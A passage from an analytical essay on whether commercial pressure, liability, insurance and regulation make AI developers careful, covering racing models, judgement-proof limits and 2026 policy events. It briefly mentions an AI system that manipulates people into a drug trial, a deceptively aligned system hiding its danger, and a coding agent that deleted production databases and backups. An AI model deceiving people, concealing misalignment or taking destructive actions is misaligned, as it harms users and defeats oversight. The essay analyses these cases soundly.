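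The argument depends heavily on what buyers know, and Askell and colleagues doubted that buyers would know much about complex AI systems. Even a fully informed buyer has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers. The evidence from actual buyers is thin and mixed. Anthropic opened its browser agent to more customers as the agent's defences improved, which suggests that the company expected customers to care about robustness. But DeepSeek's models became popular despite their weak robustness. Buyers influence the models that a laboratory keeps for its own research only indirectly, through the revenue that funds it.

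### Responsible development as a collective action problem

Askell and colleagues, who then all worked at OpenAI, did not think that companies wanted to be reckless. They believed that many would prefer to keep risks close to the level that is best for society, but feared losing ground to competitors who took less care. This is a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each has a reason not to. They named five conditions that make cooperation easier:

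- *High trust*: companies expect the others to do their part.
- *Shared upside*: all of them gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- *Low exposure*: a company that cooperates when others do not loses little.
- *Low advantage*: a company gains little by not cooperating when others do.
- *Shared downside*: all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

A catastrophe that ruined every developer would satisfy the last condition very well, but the low-exposure condition is harder to satisfy. By Gan's formula, a laboratory's chance of winning the market would drop from 33% to about 17% if it fell a year behind two evenly matched rivals.

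The problem also depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that companies entering a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They also said that AI development may have no finish line. The losers in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race never get another chance, but a company that loses its lead in a continuing race might win it back.

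In a race without a finish line, rivals also have time to respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can each speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, g, which is a fraction of the firms' maximum development speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could occur that would end both firms' profits.

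Two evenly matched firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety. Racing makes their profits grow faster, and keeping pace makes them likelier to survive. Keeping pace is worth at least as much to them if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is roughly the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate. Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Suppose profits would grow at 50% a year if both firms raced, and safety advances at 60% of full speed. Both firms would then prefer to race unless the danger was at least 0.4 × 50%, or 20% a year. That is an alarming level of risk for two firms to accept, and it follows from their own profits alone.

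Above that threshold, whether the firms cooperate depends on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable, so two firms in identical circumstances could end up doing either. When the danger is high enough, perpetual racing is no longer stable. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms also make restraint easier.

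In Gan's model, laboratories cannot keep a voluntary promise to slow down, because each one chooses a fixed pace and so cannot punish a rival that breaks its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and start racing again if a rival does, which gives each a reason to hold back. This works less well when a firm can hide its progress, because the longer it keeps an AI model secret before release, the larger the lead it can build before the other firm responds. When firms cooperate in this way, knowing more about a rival makes the race safer, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that it can make the race more dangerous.

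### One person's share of the risk

Companies cannot race if their staff refuse to take part, and staff scruples were one of the forces in premise 5. Katja Grace argued in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that such scruples might not be enough, even among people who care about humanity's survival.

One of her examples is a person who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The person believes that AI systems like this one are gradually taking power from humanity, and cares about that. But hiring this one AI adds very little to the problem, so the person won't pay thousands of dollars to avoid it.

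In another example, someone has to choose between deploying the largest model yet and trying to call off the project. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career, and calling off the project would hurt their career more than that. If somebody else would deploy the model anyway, they have even less reason to object.

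The argument is strongest when the danger seems small or distant. If the same person thought the chance was 20%, the risk could be as bad for them as losing up to two careers, and they might well refuse. The argument also assumes that objecting requires a large personal sacrifice. An employee who would not resign might still sign a letter asking all developers to slow down, since a common rule would protect humanity without putting their employer behind its competitors.

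### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. These models would lead us to expect such a change. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the old pledge left Anthropic highly exposed if nobody else stopped, and the new policy reduces that exposure.

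The condition about a lead also resembles the cooperative strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the firm in front pauses while the one behind catches up. But a policy like this doesn't restrain anyone when the leading developers are level, which is when the pressure to cut corners may be greatest. Anthropic has still slowed some of its work since the policy change, for example by delaying part of its training by six weeks. The change shows that competition weakened a promise, but it doesn't show that Anthropic will never hold back.

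In July, employees used an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask for a way out of the race. The letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of frontier AI. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signatories were asking for a way to reduce the danger that does not depend on one person's sacrifice, which Grace's argument suggests individuals lack.

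In September, after that summer's security incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported the call.

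According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of concerns about safety and security. The delay is a fair example of a company restraining itself without a common rule. Gan's model suggests that such restraint does some good, but much less than it would if every developer did the same.

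The chief executives' support is hard to interpret. Critics of government intervention warn that such intervention could mainly protect established companies from new competitors. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that a firm may also want common rules because they would remove the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Both motives are commercial, so a company could sincerely want a slower race and still develop AI as fast as it can until its competitors agree to slow down.

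The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company committed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

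As Gan points out, the accord is voluntary and has no penalties or provisions on speed. In Gan's model, each laboratory would therefore have as much reason to hurry as before. The audits could still help if they led companies to do more safety work. Raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% at every laboratory would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would lose part of the benefit by also putting more computing power into capability research.

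It is too early to say whether the companies have kept the accord, and outsiders may struggle to tell, because the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results. METR's study inside Anthropic gave outsiders some of the access that Amodei had proposed, but only at one company. There is no sign yet of a coordinated slowdown. Developers released a burst of new flagship models in November, but they broke no promise by doing so, since none of them had agreed to a limit on speed.

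## What liability, insurance and regulation add

Courts, insurers and regulators can raise L, the developer's private loss from a failure it caused. A profit-seeking firm responds to a higher L by taking more care. Premise 5 fails if these institutions raise L enough to change what developers build before a catastrophe occurs.

### The judgement-proof problem

A company cannot pay more than it has, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this limit affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything he owns. For the same reason, a power company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe.

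An AI developer worth $1 trillion is in this position once the possible harm exceeds $1 trillion. Suppose the law makes it pay for all the harm its system causes, and safety spending reduces the risk of failure as in the earlier invented example:

| Harm from a failure | Most the developer can lose | What it spends on safety | What would be best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $99 million | $99 million |
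| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $315 million | $315 million |
| $50 trillion | $1 trillion | $315 million | $2.2 billion |

The developer takes the same precautions against a $50 trillion disaster as against a $1 trillion one, so the risk of the larger disaster is about seven times as high as it should be. Below the ceiling, though, more liability leads to more safety.

The owners can lose much more than victims could collect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, while investors have discussed valuing it at over $1 trillion. Most of that value is profit it has yet to earn, which would be lost if a court award bankrupted it. Victims might also have to share what was left with suppliers, since Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

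After an extinction, no court would collect anything. The prospect of a lawsuit over extinction therefore adds nothing to L.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took less than proper care. In the invented example, proper care against a $4 trillion harm costs about $631 million and frees the developer from liability. Its cheapest careless option costs the same, with $315 million spent on safety and an expected loss of $316 million. The developer would therefore take proper care against any harm up to four times its own value. Against a $50 trillion harm, it would take less than proper care and risk being held liable.

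But to find a developer negligent, a court has to know what proper care is. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that American courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might fail.

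Weil would prefer strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, as people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers already do. A developer would then have a reason to go beyond the standard precautions, but that incentive would stop growing once the harm reached the developer's own value, instead of four times that value.

### Punishing near misses

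Weil proposes to overcome this limit by making developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, cannot find enough volunteers honestly, and manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but the case has also revealed that its system deceives people to reach its goal. The court would add punitive damages for the much larger harm such a system might have done.

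If a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion and there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could make developers pay for the whole risk, on average, by charging $50 billion for each near miss. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the charge would have to be $5 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil accepts that his proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes, and that otherwise something like the approval process for new medicines may be necessary.

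The events of 2026 suggest that minor incidents are common, but it is much less clear how many were related to a possible catastrophe. A deceptively aligned system might produce no near misses at all.

Developers might also learn to prevent the incidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the greater danger. Weil conceded this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal. He would base damages on how much the precautions that would have prevented the smaller harm would also have reduced the risk of a disaster. A court would have to estimate both that reduction and how bad the disaster would have been.

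American law would have to change first. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that did not occur. Other legal scholars want liability mainly to fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, and he was still arguing for punitive damages in a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised for February.

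### Compulsory insurance

A company has little reason to insure itself against harm it could never pay for. Someone with $30,000 in assets who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of his premium on losses he would not otherwise bear. Some proposals would therefore make insurance compulsory.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 in assets who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected loss is $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a $5,000 premium, so he bears more of the expected cost before any harm occurs. He also gains more by being careful, because lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point cuts his premium by $500, whereas without insurance it would cut his expected loss by only $100.

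Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful each customer is. If it can't, careful and careless customers pay the same premium, and they have less reason to take care than they had without insurance. Shavell found that requiring a minimum level of assets may then be better, although that would shut out some small companies whose work is worth the risk.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers could make leading AI developers safer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the research. Insurers can reduce harm by inspecting companies, charging careless ones more, refusing coverage or funding safety research. For example, car insurers jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars withstand crashes. Trout expects insurers to help most with rare disasters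 that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers already put some pressure on companies to sell them safe products.

For the largest developers, however, insurance adds little to what they could already pay in damages. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and Anthropic has more than six times that on hand. Under the usual rule that Shavell studied, a company can meet the insurance requirement by showing that it has enough assets, so Anthropic might not have to buy insurance at all. By contrast, if a developer worth $100 million had a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm, full cover would cost it $200 million a year, and it would have to become much safer or close.

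Trout therefore sees a different role for insurance among the largest developers. Each of them has too little reason to pay for safety research that also helps its rivals, or to protect a reputation that the whole industry shares. Founders also tend to be overconfident. Trout would use the law to bring the few major developers into one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own. It would cover only catastrophes and could fund research for all the developers it insures. The law would bar developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries.

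The insurer would still have to judge how careful each developer was, and that may be too hard. Even METR, with its rare access to Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the pace of progress there. An insurer that misjudged new models year after year could make developers less careful.

### Bonds that pay out when a system goes rogue

Another proposal is modeled on the catastrophe bond, which passes the risk of natural disasters to investors. A developer would sell a bond, and a third party would hold the investors' money. If an AI system misbehaved in a way covered by the bond's terms, some or all of the money would go to the victims. Otherwise the investors would get it back with interest.

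Suppose investors buy $1 billion of these bonds and believe there is a 2% chance each year of losing everything. They will want roughly two percentage points more interest than a safe bond pays, which costs the developer about $20 million a year. If the developer can convince investors that it has halved the risk, it saves about $10 million a year, so it has a reason to produce evidence of robustness even if nothing ever goes wrong.

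The weakness is that the developer writes the terms. Vague terms would worry investors, so they would demand more interest, as intended. They are also meant to demand more if the terms are too narrow, but narrow terms make them less likely to lose their money, so they might accept less interest on a bond that was almost certain never to pay out. The bond also compensates victims only up to the amount investors put in. Investors would have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction either, since they would not survive to bear the loss.

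### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have become warier of AI. Several large ones, including AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts much of the standard policy wording for American insurers published exclusions for generative AI. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion goes further and excludes any claim arising from anybody's use, deployment or development of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

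Insurers do not have to use these exclusions. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its own, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*. In April, the law firm Jones Day advised clients in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that many traditional policies still covered losses from AI.

Insurers that cover cyberattacks have moved in the opposite direction, and leading ones now state that their policies include security failures caused by AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. These policies also tend to be written for break-ins. In April 2026, a coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted its production databases and backups in nine seconds. The agent had valid credentials, so an insurance claim might fail because nobody had broken in.

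Insurers worry more about many simultaneous losses than about one large loss. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. But a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds signs that incidents are becoming rarer relative to AI use, while the largest possible loss from a single incident is growing. If that continues, rare disasters could make up most of insurers' expected losses.

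Developers cannot buy nearly enough insurance for such disasters. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is 0.005% of the value of a trillion-dollar developer. The head of Testudo, a company that insures AI risks, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it.

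The exclusions give Shah's view some support. A business whose insurance no longer covers AI mistakes has to pay for the losses itself, so it has more reason to insist that the products it buys are robust.

### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). These companies must test their models, including against deliberate attack. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw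 it.

Under the Act, a company that published its risks but did nothing about them would be breaking the law. But the Act sets no level of robustness that a general-purpose model must reach, and the test results it requires fall far short of a guarantee. It explicitly requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses job applicants, to be robust, but lawmakers have postponed those duties until December 2027 and August 2028.

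American states have mainly required disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, but only from 2028. An audit can confirm that a developer followed its safety plan even if the plan was inadequate.

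On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The inquiry could lead to penalties or binding orders, but it does not itself require developers to make their models more robust.

The White House accord is voluntary, but it might still matter in court. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal force, because American judges consider what precautions were reasonable as well as what was customary. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver even though most tugboats did not, since a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that had signed the accord and then ignored its own auditor could similarly struggle to argue that it had been careful.

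According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could also help enforce the accord. If a company's staff had reported a safety problem internally, an insurer might in some cases refuse to cover the directors' personal liability. The startup founder described this fear to Sotala in 2016. It might make directors more careful, but it would also give them a reason to discourage such reports.

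The EU has been less ambitious about liability than about regulation. It abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement a revised directive on defective products, which covers software and does not require victims to prove negligence. A developer could still argue that unpredictable behaviour is not a defect if nobody knows how to eliminate it.

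### How large the fines are

The largest fine that the EU can impose on the provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so the most it could pay for a violation penalised in 2026 is about $138 million. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was $16.29 billion, or about $90 million a day, so the maximum fine comes to a day and a half of revenue. (Annual accounts in an American prospectus have to be audited, but half-year accounts usually are not, so the second figure should count as unaudited.)

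The fine looks larger next to Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year, which was $693 million (also unaudited). A $138 million fine would have increased that loss by a fifth. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a far larger net loss of $80.7 billion, but this was mostly the result of accounting charges as the company's valuation rose.

The maximum fine will also grow with the company, reaching nearly $1 billion after another year of growth at the pace of early 2026. In the invented example, a firm that stands to lose $1 billion spends $9 million on safety, so even a fine of that size would do little to deter a developer from research it expected to earn billions. New York's maximum fine is less than Anthropic's revenue for one hour.

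The Commission's power to take a model off the market could cost a developer far more. A developer that lost its European customers for several months would lose revenue and lose ground to its rivals, as Cruise did without its permits. It might take considerable care to avoid this.

### What "alone" leaves out

The law already determines much of what a failure costs, as it did for the banks that Anderson compared. Commercial pressure therefore partly reflects the law, although the word "alone" suggests that the law is added later.

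The law also provides the most important cap on owners' losses. Shareholders in a limited company can lose their investment but normally nothing more, even if the company causes harm worth many times its value. Without that rule, victims could pursue shareholders' other property, so the cap would be higher, though it would still exist because nobody can pay for a $50 trillion disaster. A developer that takes risks because its owners' losses are limited is therefore responding to company law as well as to the market.

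Premise 5 is already doubtful for ordinary failures, because victims can sue, regulators can investigate, and California has taken OpenAI to court over its incidents. These pressures do much less to prevent a catastrophe. Compensation comes too late, insurance covers only about $20 billion, and the fines are small. Punitive damages for near misses could put pressure on developers before a catastrophe, but they are still only a proposal.

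The remaining check is regulators who can stop a model. The EU's powers apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, but laboratories would most plausibly reach transformative AI through models they use for their own research. Kierans and colleagues warn that regulators may not even be able to see such systems. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic presents AI that helps build its own successors as the core of its business plan, and tells investors that without such AI it will lose to its rivals.
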